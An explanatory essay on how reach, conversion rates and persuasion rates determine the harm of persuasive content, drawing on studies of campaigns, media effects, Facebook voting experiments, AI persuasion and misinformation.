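# How reach and conversion rates determine the harm of persuasive content

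## How reach and conversion rate combine

Persuasive content is any message whose sender has an interest in changing what other people believe or do, such as an advertisement, a campaign leaflet, a slanted news programme or a false rumour about vaccines. Writers have disagreed about its power for at least a century. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence by two economists, traces one view to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who in 1922 thought citizens were more or less helpless against skilled persuaders. Other writers saw advertising and propaganda as a fairly efficient way of supplying information.

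How many people a message changes depends on two quantities. Reach is the number of different people who see the message at least once. The conversion rate is the share of those people who then do or believe what the message urges. A convert, in what follows, is someone who holds a view or acts in a way that they would not have without the message. The simplest model multiplies the two quantities:

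expected converts = reach × conversion rate

A hypothetical flyer that reaches 5,000 readers and converts 1 in 10,000 yields 0.5 expected converts, which is an average over many such flyers. Each reader has a 0.9999 probability of not converting, so the probability that none of them converts is 0.9999^5,000 ≈ e^−0.5, or about 61%. The chance of at least one convert is therefore about 39%. A hypothetical post that reaches 50 million people and converts 1 in a million yields 50 expected converts, and the chance that it converts no one is negligible. The post is a hundred times less persuasive per reader than the flyer, but it yields a hundred times as many expected converts because it reaches ten thousand times as many people.

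The type of harm determines whether the expected number of converts or the chance of at least one matters more. If a message urges an attack, a single convert may be enough. If it urges people to vote a certain way, the harm grows with the number of converts, and fifty votes scattered over a large country will almost never change the result.

The 39% figure also depends on readers deciding independently, which friends often don't do. If the flyer converted people only in groups of five, the expected number of converts would still be 0.5, but the chance of converting anyone would drop to about 10%.

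### Receiving a message and accepting it

A person can scroll past a post, or carry a flyer from the doormat to the bin, and take in nothing. It therefore helps to split the conversion rate in two:

conversion rate = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Receiving a message here means noticing and understanding it, not just seeing it. The best-known version of the split between receiving and accepting is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, which the political scientist John Zaller set out in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. The third step, sampling, concerns how people answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind. Zaller (2012) acknowledges in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the model's parts were older. The psychologist William McGuire had already listed a longer chain, which Fournier, Cutler and colleagues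 (2005) give in *Who Responds to Election Campaigns?* as exposure, attention, comprehension, yielding, memorising, retrieval and activation. Most later work reduces these steps to reception and acceptance.

Separating the two chances matters because the same trait can raise one and lower the other. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they know enough to recognise and reject the ones that clash with their values. People who ignore politics would be easier to sway, but they seldom hear the messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inattentive people receive a message 10% of the time and accept it 30% of the times they receive it, for a conversion rate of 3%. Moderately attentive people might receive it 50% of the time and accept it 20% of those times, for 10%. Very attentive people might receive it 90% of the time and accept it 5% of those times, for 4.5%. The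 moderately attentive group is then the most likely to be persuaded. The political scientist Philip Converse proposed this pattern in 1962, and *Bringing Converse Back In* (1990) extends it to congressional and presidential elections.

The model's account of reception fits real voters better than its account of acceptance. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested both on a survey of 3,609 voters in the 1988 Canadian election, whose main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. They counted voters as having received the parties' messages if they could say which parties wanted closer ties with the United States. In the most politically aware third of the sample, 65% could, compared with 30% in the least aware third. But among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion to their existing leanings, although Zaller's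 account of acceptance requires them to be. The test covers only one election and one issue, and knowing a party's position is a rough measure of having heard its case.

Fournier and Cutler's group kept the two steps but measured the second differently. In a survey of 2,252 eligible voters during the 2003 Ontario election, they predicted acceptance from ambivalence, meaning that a voter had reasons to support more than one party. Campaign events shifted votes mostly among people who were both well informed and ambivalent. A single average rate would have understated the effect on these voters and overstated it for everyone else.

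The two steps also explain why different kinds of study give such different numbers for similar messages. In a survey experiment, researchers assign recruited participants a message and then ask their views. Many of these studies use forced exposure, which means participants must read, watch or discuss the message. This pushes the chance of reception close to 1, so the result mainly measures acceptance. In a field experiment, researchers deliver messages in ordinary life to randomly chosen people, who may ignore them, so the result measures both steps together. Suppose a message wins over 2% of people made to read it, but only 5% of people shown it in a feed take it in. It then wins over 0.1% of the people shown it in the feed, and multiplying the platform's reach by 2% would overstate the number of converts twentyfold.

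### Counting only the people who changed

Some people who do what a message urges would have done it anyway. The flyer and post examples above are simple because they leave these people out. In most real cases, they are the majority of those who act, so multiplying reach by conversion rate greatly overstates how many people the message persuaded.

Economists handle this with the persuasion rate, the share of those who received a message and were not already persuaded who changed because of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow compute it by comparing a treatment group, which a campaign targets, with a control group, which it does not:

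f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here f is the persuasion rate in percent, y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that adopt the behaviour, and e_T and e_C are the shares of those groups that receive the message. The share of people who would adopt the behaviour without the message is y_0. Researchers often cannot observe y_0 and use y_C instead, which is safe when few people in the control group receive the message or when its effect is small.

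The formula comes from adding up the people who act in each group. A share y_0 would act without the message. Of the remaining 1 − y_0, a fraction e receives the message, and a fraction f of those acts because of it. Total adoption in a group is therefore y_0 + e × f × (1 − y_0), with f as a fraction. Subtracting the control group's total from the treatment group's removes y_0, and solving for f gives the formula. The derivation assumes that exposure is random and that f is the same for everybody, and both assumptions cause problems later.

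DellaVigna and Gentzkow's own illustration is a mailing that urges people to vote. Turnout in the treatment group rises by one percentage point, which looks feeble. But only 10% of the group received the mailer, and 80% would have voted in any case. So f = 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50%. (The example is hypothetical; they put the persuasion rate of real get-out-the-vote mailers in one New Haven experiment at about 1%.)

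In heads, the result is less mysterious. Out of 1,000 voters, 100 receive the mailer. Eighty of those would vote anyway, which leaves 20 to persuade. Turnout rises by 10 people, and 10 is half of 20. The same ten voters produce very different percentages depending on the denominator:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much did turnout rise in the whole group? | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
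| What share of the people reached voted (the conversion rate)? | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| What share of the people reached were converts? | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| What share of the persuadable people reached were converts (the persuasion rate)? | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| What share of the voters reached voted because of the mailer? | 10 of 90 | 11% |

Multiplying reach by the conversion rate gives 90 converts, but only 10 people were converted. The correct calculation is reach × (1 − y_0) × f, or 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10.

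Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, call the last row of the table the backward persuasion rate and the ordinary rate the forward rate. The backward rate is the share of people who did the harmful thing who did it because of the message, so it can be the more useful of the two for judging harm. Jun and Lee also point out that a small overall effect has two possible causes: there may be few people left to persuade, or the message may be weak among those who remain. The sender needs a better audience in the first case and a better message in the second.

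All of this assumes that a message never drives people away. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, a 2025 companion paper, calls that effect backlash and includes in it reactions of distrust, annoyance and perceived coercion. A message that wins 100 people and repels 100 others shows a net effect of zero. Jun and Lee show that if backlash is possible, the ratio in the formula is only a lower bound on the true persuasion rate.

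### Who counts as reached

The denominator e_T − e_C is often the least certain number in the calculation. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007), which introduced the persuasion rate, studied 9,256 American towns, some of which had the conservative channel Fox News on cable by 2000. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it. To turn this gain into a persuasion rate, DellaVigna and Kaplan needed the size of the audience, which they measured in two ways. Fox News persuaded 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers if the audience included anyone who recalled watching the channel in the past seven days, and 11 to 28% if it included only people whose viewing diary showed at least one full half hour in the week.

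Both calculations give the same number of votes and differ only in how they divide it into reach and rate. This makes it easy to misuse borrowed figures, because a reach and a rate can be multiplied only if they use the same definition of the audience. In one version of the estimates, for example, cable access enlarged the broad audience by 12.7% of residents, and the persuasion rate for the narrow audience was 11.6%. Multiplying these gives an effect of about 1.5 points, more than three times the 0.4 points that DellaVigna and Kaplan found in the towns.

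Researchers without audience figures sometimes assume that the message reached everyone in the treatment group, which makes the estimated persuasion rate a lower bound. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, estimates a persuasion rate for donations of 0.94% under this assumption. If the message reached only a tenth as many people, the same donations would imply a rate of about 9.45%.

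Mistakes about which individuals saw a message can make its effect look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the people recorded as having seen it had not, and a fifth of those recorded as not having seen it had, the measured difference between the groups is 60% of the true one, however large the sample. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, attributed some of the many null findings on media effects outside the laboratory to errors like this. After adjusting for them in data on the 1980 presidential campaign, he found several strong effects, especially for network television news.

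### When reach grows

A conversion rate measured on one audience may not hold for a larger one. The average rate is total converts divided by total reach. The marginal rate is the rate among the next people reached, so it determines how many converts more reach would add.

A hypothetical newsletter goes to 10,000 enthusiasts and converts 1% of them, or 100 people. A platform then shows it to another 990,000 people with little interest in the subject, who convert at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and add about ten converts. The total is about 110, whereas someone who applied the original 1% rate to the full million would have expected 10,000.

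The marginal conversion rate does not always fall as a message spreads, though. The first people it reaches have often sought it out, and many already agree with it. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had a smaller effect in Republican congressional districts, possibly because fewer people there remained to be convinced. Converse's argument about moderately attentive voters also suggests that the rate may rise as a message spreads from political obsessives to people with a passing interest, then fall as it reaches people who pay no attention.

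Differences between people also make the persuasion-rate formula unreliable. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, proved that it does not, in general, give the persuasion rate of any actual population, and that it can exceed 100% when y_C stands in for y_0. Suppose 60% of a town's residents would act without seeing a message. The message newly reaches 10% of residents, none of whom would have acted otherwise, and persuades half of them, so adoption rises by 5 percentage points. The formula divides 0.05 by 0.1 and then by 0.4, the share of the whole town left to persuade, and returns 125%. The second divisor should be the persuadable share of the people newly reached, which is 1, giving a persuasion rate of 50%.

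Jun and Lee recommend narrower quantities. The local persuasion rate applies to people who receive a message only because somebody made it available to them. The marginal persuasion rate applies to people at the edge of receiving the message. Estimating the marginal rate requires something that affects exposure and varies by degrees, such as the strength of a television signal, and few studies have that. Applying a persuasion rate from a study of one audience to another audience is therefore a guess, which gets less reliable the more the audiences differ.

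A related problem is that platforms often count exposures, where one exposure is one person seeing a message once. Fifty million exposures could be 50 million people, or 5 million people who saw the post ten times each. The difference matters because repeat exposures seem to add less than first ones. If every exposure had the same one-in-a-million chance of success, regardless of earlier exposures, the two audiences would yield about the same number of conversions. Since 1912, when the advertiser Shryer put codes in his classified advertisements to trace replies, a number of studies have found diminishing returns to repeating the same advertisement. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report this finding mainly for large numbers of repetitions, so a second or third exposure may still add something, but a fortieth probably adds very little.

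### From attitudes to acts

In the model Zaller (1992) presents in *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, people carry a mix of considerations for and against a position. A message adds to the mix, which permanently shifts the chance that they will answer one way or the other. Zaller rejected the picture, suggested by the word "convert", of a person dropping one belief and taking up another. If a message raises 1,000 people's chance of voting yes from 40% to 41%, the expected result is ten extra yes votes, though nobody could identify the ten people. The difference between slight shifts and full conversions doesn't affect the vote count, but it matters more for acts that demand commitment, because a thousand slight shifts in mood need not produce ten people ready to do something drastic.

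Many studies ask people to place themselves on a scale instead of measuring what they do. The studies then report the average change, often in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), so that results from different scales can be compared. An average rise of one point on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved one point, or that one person in fifty moved fifty points. The same average might therefore mean no changed votes in the first case and many in the second.

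Even people who completely change their stated opinion may not change their vote. Looking back on his model after twenty years, Zaller gave much weight to work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found strong evidence that party leaders can change their supporters' opinions on major issues, but also that these new opinions had little effect on which candidates the supporters chose. In Zaller's words, they "parrot the party line, but do not vote it." He added that Lenz's results cover a few cases over short periods, and that the new opinions might come to matter more with time. Until someone shows that they do, the number of changed survey answers is a poor measure of how many votes changed.

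### Large populations multiply errors too

Multiplying a small rate by a large population multiplies the uncertainty in the rate by the same factor. DellaVigna and Kaplan's lowest estimate of the persuasion rate for Fox News was 3.39%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 1.51 points. This gives a 95% range of about 0.4% to 6.4%, or roughly 4,000 to 64,000 converts per million non-Republican viewers. The uncertainty is the same relative to the estimate, but a single figure of 34,000 suggests more precision than the data support.

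The problem becomes much harder at the rates in the opening examples. If an experiment shows a post to 5,000 people, withholds it from 5,000 others, and asks both groups a yes-or-no question on which opinion divides evenly, the 95% range around the result is about 2 points either way. Among 50 million people, that is plus or minus nearly a million, so the experiment cannot distinguish 50 converts from none, or from several hundred thousand. Detecting an effect of one in a million at the usual standard would require about two trillion people in each group.

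A message's effect on rare acts is easier to study than its effect on evenly divided opinions, because almost nobody commits the acts without the message, so a few cases would stand out. But low conversion rates are still hard to rule out. If 10,000 people see a message and none of them acts on it, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a message that reached 50 million people would lead 15,000 of them to act.

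## The case that reach makes weak messages harmful

If tens of millions of people see a message, an experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence that the message is harmless. Some researchers go further and argue that reach explains most of the difference in how many minds messages change, and that persuasive skill explains rather little.

### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

Most studies of persuasive content show people a message and measure how their attitudes or behaviour change. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that this focus neglects exposure, or reach (the number of people who see a message), which varies more than persuasiveness. High-reach content is often seen by tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average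 ones. An average message with a huge audience should therefore usually have a larger total effect than a highly persuasive message with an average audience.

Suppose a typical post reaches 2,000 people and converts 1 in 10,000 of them, which gives 0.2 expected converts. A post that is five times as persuasive with the same reach gives one. A typical post that reaches 400,000 people gives 40. A post that reaches only 2,000 people would have to convert 1 in 50 of them to match that.

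Reach matters more here because the two quantities multiply, so the one that varies by larger factors has more influence on the product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(converts) = log(reach) + log(conversion rate)

Suppose reach typically varies between messages by a factor of 10 and the conversion rate by a factor of 1.6, and the two are unrelated. In base-10 logarithms, those are standard deviations of 1 and about 0.2, or variances of 1 and 0.04. Reach then accounts for 1/1.04, or about 96%, of the variance in the logarithm of the number of converts.

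Decent evidence suggests that persuasiveness varies little. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The typical choice had a correlation of about 0.10 with persuasiveness, so it explained about 1% of the variation in people's responses. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages from 24 language models, the largest of which were several orders of magnitude bigger than the smallest. Further increases in size added less and less persuasiveness.

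Tailoring helps more, but not by a factor of ten. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) is the best-known study of advertisements that match the viewer's personality. According to Scientific American, matched advertisements in experiments on more than 3.5 million people brought 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. That gain is valuable to an advertiser, but showing the ordinary advertisement to 50% more people would bring the same extra purchases if they responded at the same rate.

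Persuasiveness varies less than reach does, even between persuaders of very different skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy in typed conversations. Ordinary members of the public moved their partners' attitudes by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 points, and AI systems by about 13 points. The AI systems were therefore less than three times as effective as ordinary people.

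Reach, by contrast, can differ severalfold even between the averages for whole categories of content. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) estimates that harmful messages on the platform potentially reach about five times as many people as normal ones. Propaganda and hateful messages had the highest reach, and misinformation had less. These estimates count everyone in the groups that received each message, including members who never opened it. Researchers have also found reach to be decisive for vaccine stories on Facebook.

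Tappin's premise about persuasiveness is hard to check, though. One post in a feed might convert 1 person in 10,000 and another 1 in a million, a hundredfold difference that a survey couldn't detect because both rates are too low. If many posts convert nobody, the ratio between the best post and a typical one is no longer a meaningful comparison.

The argument also assumes that reach and persuasiveness are roughly independent, which may not be true. Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* reports that when the research group Harmony Labs tested a series of videos on Facebook, the viral ones were not necessarily the persuasive ones, and in some cases videos with more views were less persuasive. This weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it, because persuasiveness would have to fall a hundredfold to cancel a hundredfold advantage in reach.

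### Small effects on very many people

The best-known demonstration that a weak message can change behaviour on a large scale is a Facebook experiment that Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. They randomly divided all American adults who opened the site on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, with a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the friends' pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

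To measure turnout, the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the version with faces voted at a rate 0.39 percentage points higher than people who saw no message, or about one extra voter for every 256 people. The version without faces had no measurable effect, although its standard error of 0.28 points means the true effect could be as large as half a point in either direction. If the estimate is right, showing that version to 60 million people would have added no voters, because reach only multiplies the effect a message already has.

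Clicks overstated the effect on voting. The faces made people 2.08 percentage points more likely to press the "I Voted" button, more than five times the increase in actual voting.

Bond and colleagues then looked at people whose friends had received the message. They defined close friends as the ones who interacted most with the user on the site, about ten per user on average. For each close friend who received the version with faces, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the assignments in simulations, 95% of the effects fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so the observed effect was just outside the range expected by chance. Messages to other friends, about 139 per user, had no detectable effect on the user's voting.

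Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. Together, these 340,000 votes equal about 0.14% of the American voting-age population at the time. Multiplying 0.39% by 60 million would give 234,000 direct votes, but the researchers counted only users they could match to voting records, which left out people who used nicknames or mistyped their details. The direct effect is also very uncertain. Its 95% range is about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points, which corresponds to about 9,000 to 110,000 votes around the estimate of 60,000.

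A conventional study would probably have missed an effect of this size, and Bond and colleagues suggest this may be why earlier research concluded that online appeals don't work. They repeated the experiment in 2012 with 120 million users. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) again reports that close ties were important in getting people to vote.

The experiment measured turnout, not whether anyone changed their opinion. The message encouraged voting, which hardly anyone objects to, so its success rate is a poor guide to how many people a message could persuade to switch parties or refuse a vaccine. The extra votes also presumably went to both parties. To help one party, Facebook would have had to show the message mainly to that party's supporters.

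Still, this was one message on one day. In *The Paradox of Small Effects*, Cunningham (2023), an economist who has worked at social media companies, points out that careful studies tend to find that media and peers barely change people's attitudes, yet attitudes to politics, religion, race and family size vary enormously between countries and over time. Genes change too slowly to explain this variation, and economic circumstances don't explain it well either, because migrants typically keep their attitudes for decades after they move. Cunningham concludes that each influence is tiny but that there are millions of them. A study that randomly assigns roommates, or measures one advertising campaign, changes only a tiny fraction of what a person sees and hears in a lifetime.

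This explanation requires effects to last and influence to travel through many weak ties as well as a few close ones. The evidence on both is mixed. In the typed conversations about British policy, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points within five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The Facebook experiment found no influence from ordinary friends on voting, although an effect too small to detect for one friend could still matter when a person has 139 of them.

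Cunningham also suggests that attitudes may depend on the average of what people see rather than the total. Suppose someone has seen 1,000 political messages that balance out. One more message in favour of a cause moves the average about a thousandth of the way towards it, too small a shift for any experiment to detect. A thousand more messages move it halfway. On this model, a single message has a negligible effect, but a sender who supplies half the political messages a person sees has a lot of influence.

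Some experimental evidence supports an effect of volume. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, exploratory analyses suggest that creators whom participants trusted more were more persuasive per video, while less trusted creators could still persuade through the quantity of their political content. In *Repetition is Persuasion* (2022), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann describes a more radical model, in which the content of a message hardly matters and people find it more persuasive each time they hear it. He notes that this conflicts with the idea that good arguments tend to win. The model also fits poorly with the diminishing returns that advertisers have found from repeating the same advertisement many times.

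### How harm grows with the number of converts

Even an accurate count of converts doesn't settle how much harm a message does, because different harms grow in different ways.

Some harm adds up person by person. If a false rumour leads a parent to refuse a vaccine, the child faces a higher risk whatever other parents do, and a thousand such parents mean roughly a thousand times the harm. A weak message with enormous reach is then exactly as bad as a strong message with a small audience, provided they produce the same number of converts. (This is only approximately true of contagious diseases, since clusters of unvaccinated people let outbreaks spread.)

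Elections instead have a threshold. Converts change who wins only if there are enough of them to overturn the result, so where they live matters a great deal. If a false story persuades 30,000 people to switch from the winning candidate to the runner-up, the margin moves by 60,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The table shows the outcome under three arrangements.

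| Where the 30,000 switchers live | Original margin | Change in margin | Results overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one contest | 50,000 | 60,000 | 1 of 1 |
| Evenly across fifty contests | 2,000 each | 1,200 each | 0 of 50 |
| 1,001 in each of as many of the fifty contests as possible | 2,000 each | 2,002 each | 29 of 50 |

Each of the fifty contests is much closer than the single one, yet the evenly spread switchers overturn none. A sender who could aim the story at particular contests would overturn 29 with the same number of people. A smaller audience in the right places can therefore be more useful than national reach to someone trying to change results.

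Someone who would otherwise have stayed at home changes the margin by one vote, while someone who switches candidates changes it by two. Thirty thousand extra voters for the runner-up would therefore not have overturned a margin of 50,000. Bond and colleagues point to the 2000 presidential election, which George Bush won by beating Al Gore by 537 votes in Florida. Gore would have won the state if 269 Bush voters had switched to him, or if he had gained 538 additional voters.

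Nobody knows the margin in advance, so the threshold protects less than it seems to. Suppose that, before election day, the candidate whom the story helps is equally likely to get any result from a defeat by 500,000 votes to a victory by 500,000 votes. Moving the margin by 60,000 votes then has a 6% chance of turning a defeat into a victory, and moving it by 30,000 has a 3% chance. The expected harm therefore still grows with each convert, even though most campaigns of this size would not change the result.

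A single convert can be enough to carry out a violent attack. If a message calling for an attack is expected to convert 0.01 people, and people decide independently, the chance of at least one convert is about 1%. With a hundred times the reach, the chance is 63%, and with a thousand times, it is more than 99.99%. Beyond that point, extra reach mainly increases the number of attacks.

With mass reach, the sender also doesn't need to know who is susceptible. If one person in 10 million would act on the appeal, a flyer that reaches 5,000 random readers has a 0.05% chance of reaching such a person. A post seen by a billion people would reach about a hundred of them. This is probably the most worrying version of the argument, because experiments can't rule out a rate that low. The arithmetic shows that a rate of one in 10 million would be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the true rate is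 that high rather than zero.

### Who can afford the reach

If reach matters more than skill, much depends on who can obtain it. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) applies this thought to AI. McKenna takes AI to be roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts and thinks that some worries about it may be overblown. The paper's central worry is that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral, political and social questions. The danger comes from who can spread arguments on a large scale, and it would exist even if those arguments were only as good as a human's.

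Cunningham's suggestion about averages would explain such dominance. If people respond to the balance of what they see, a sender needs a large share of the arguments in circulation, not unusually good ones. Two rival senders with equal reach would largely cancel each other out, but nothing would offset a sender with no rival.

The cost of sending messages limits who can use weak ones at scale. Suppose it costs ten cents to show one person a message, and the message converts one person in a thousand. Each convert then costs $100, and the 30,000 switchers in the election example cost $3 million. A large company or a government can easily afford that, but a local campaign group cannot. If the price fell to a tenth of a cent, the same campaign would cost $30,000. Spam can be profitable with a tiny response rate because messages cost almost nothing to send.

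Cheap persuasion could also reduce the concentration of influence, because more people can afford it. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that it might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. But they also describe how influence could become concentrated in the companies that build the most persuasive systems, even if every campaign had the same tools, because those companies can decide which positions the systems will argue for.

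McKenna's premise that AI is about as persuasive as humans is now out of date for typed conversation, in which AI beats experts. This strengthens the worry, since whoever controls distribution may now also have better arguments to distribute. But being persuasive does not bring an audience. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, platforms control access through authentication and verification, so a sender with a very persuasive AI may still reach few people. Getting a million people to read an argument may still be expensive, even though AI can produce arguments cheaply.

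### The dispute over misinformation

The psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues raised a similar concern about false content in a 2024 commentary in *Nature*, arguing that online misinformation is a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Scientific American's *Combating misinformation runs deeper than swatting away fake news* contrasts the commentary with another paper in the same issue, which reviewed evidence that exposure to misinformation is low and concentrated.

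*Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) rejects two reasons for playing down misinformation: that it is rare, and that it does not causally influence notable political or behavioural outcomes. *Misinformation is a threat to society* (van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2024) also argues that the effects of misinformation are clear and measurable.

Scale partly supports their reply about rarity. Suppose a platform has a billion users who each see 100 posts a day, and 1% of those posts are false. Users then see false posts a billion times a day. Those views could be spread across a billion people who see one false post each, or concentrated among 10 million people who see only false posts. If those 10 million are already committed partisans, the false posts may change few votes. But if a message can cause harm by moving a single reader to violence, an audience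 of 10 million may be enough.

Whether misinformation changes what people do is harder to establish. *Misinformation is a symptom*, a reply to Ecker and colleagues, agrees that misinformation should not be ignored and that it shapes which false beliefs people hold, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But it denies that misinformation therefore causes people to refuse vaccines. It argues that polarisation and widespread mistrust make people receptive to false claims, and that these claims are a sign of those deeper problems.

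If that is right, most people who believe a false claim and act on it would have done the same without it, but in a large population the exceptions could still be numerous. If two million people believed a false claim about a vaccine and refused it, and 99% of them would have refused anyway, the claim would still have caused 20,000 refusals. It would have caused none, however many people saw it, if all two million would have refused anyway.

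## The case that mass reach changes few minds

Research on election campaigns suggests that people who act on a message would usually have acted the same way without it. In the 1940s, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed the same American voters several times during a presidential campaign. They found that the campaign mostly reinforced choices people had already made and few voters switched sides. In 1960, Joseph Klapper reviewed the wider research on mass media and reached a similar conclusion, which political scientists call the "minimal effects" view.

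Critics objected that two campaigns might each have large effects that cancel out. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) describes the objection that one side's advertising prompts a response from the other, so the electorate barely moves even though the advertising works. An experiment that picks individual voters at random can rule this out, unlike a survey of the whole electorate, because the rival campaign doesn't know who is in the treatment group and can't aim its response at them.

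Laboratory experiments also seemed to conflict with the minimal effects view, because persuasion looked easy in them. Carl Hovland, a psychologist who had run many such experiments, argued in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (1959) that experiments and surveys produced different results because they studied different situations. People in a laboratory hear the message whether or not they would have chosen to, while political messages in ordinary life mostly reach people who already agree with them. Experimenters also tend to pick topics on which opinions are weak, whereas campaign surveys cover choices that voters care about. An accurate laboratory result can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of the same message in a newspaper.

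### Three misperceptions about online misinformation

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) make a similar case about social media in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They name three common misperceptions: that the average user sees a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are the main reason people see it, and that social media is one of the main causes of wider problems such as polarisation.

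Skeptics mainly object that people quote exposure figures without saying how much else the audience saw. Facebook reported that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds, or one item in 25,000. If people respond to the balance of everything they see, as Cunningham suggested, such a small share will move almost nobody. Total reach is the relevant figure when the concern is a single violent convert.

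Even a low average overstates what a typical user sees, because a small minority sees most of the false content. (On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election.)

Budak and colleagues base their view of algorithms partly on an experiment that switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had shown them more content from politically like-minded sources but less from untrustworthy ones. Three months on the chronological feed had no measurable effect on a range of political attitudes. On YouTube, only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and many viewers of those channels subscribed to them or followed links from other sites.

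There is less evidence on whether social media causes wider problems. Heavy users are often more hostile to the other party, but the best experiments in which Americans gave up Facebook found no measurable effect on that hostility, although disagreement over policy did fall. Budak and colleagues think the total effect of social media on society probably can't be determined. This is a fair criticism of people who blame social media for polarisation, but it also means that nobody can show the total effect is small.

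The paper recommends focusing on the small groups with heavy exposure rather than the average user, measuring what happens in those groups and holding platforms accountable for it. Effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly, so an occasional false post should have little lasting effect, but a person who sees such posts every day may never have time to forget them. David Rothschild, a Microsoft economist and co-author of the paper, makes the same argument in Undark's interview *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, where he places the harm in "extreme pockets".

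Many heavy consumers of false posts sought them out because they already agreed with them, so the posts did not convert them. The posts might still push some of these people to act on their views. Researchers would need much better data on these groups to find out how often that happens, which is a good argument for the recommendation.

### Experiments on campaign contact

Kalla and Broockman provide the best evidence that political messages often fail even when people receive them. They combined 40 existing field studies of mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising in American elections with nine new studies of their own. For the new ones they worked with an organisation that sends canvassers from door to door. In most of these studies, the organisation first recruited voters for online surveys on a wide range of subjects. Canvassers then visited them, confirmed who had answered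 the door, and delivered either a case for a candidate or an unrelated placebo message. Later surveys compared the two groups. (Two of the nine studies instead compared changes over time between voters who did and did not receive a visit, which requires stronger assumptions.)

Kalla and Broockman's best guess from existing studies was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was 1 in 175. When they added their own studies, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% range from −0.50 to 1.66.

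"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" calls persuading 1 in 800 voters "substantively zero". That is true for a campaign that pays canvassers by the hour. But if a platform could show an equally effective message to 10 million voters at almost no cost, 1 in 800 would mean 12,500 votes, and 1 in 175 would mean about 57,000. The data are equally compatible with no votes.

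Incompetent canvassing doesn't explain the result, because the same organisation raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016 and support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. The existing studies also show clear effects in primaries and referendums, where voters can't follow a party label.

Contact early in a general election campaign also worked, but the effect didn't last. Four studies measured the effect soon after the contact and again later. In three of them, the second measurement came closer to election day or after it. In the fourth, the Texas television study, the effect had faded within a week, many months before the election. Three of the four studies also tried the same kind of contact late in the campaign. The table gives the effects that Kalla and Broockman report, in percentage points.

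| Type of contact and election | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, US Senate seat in Ohio | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
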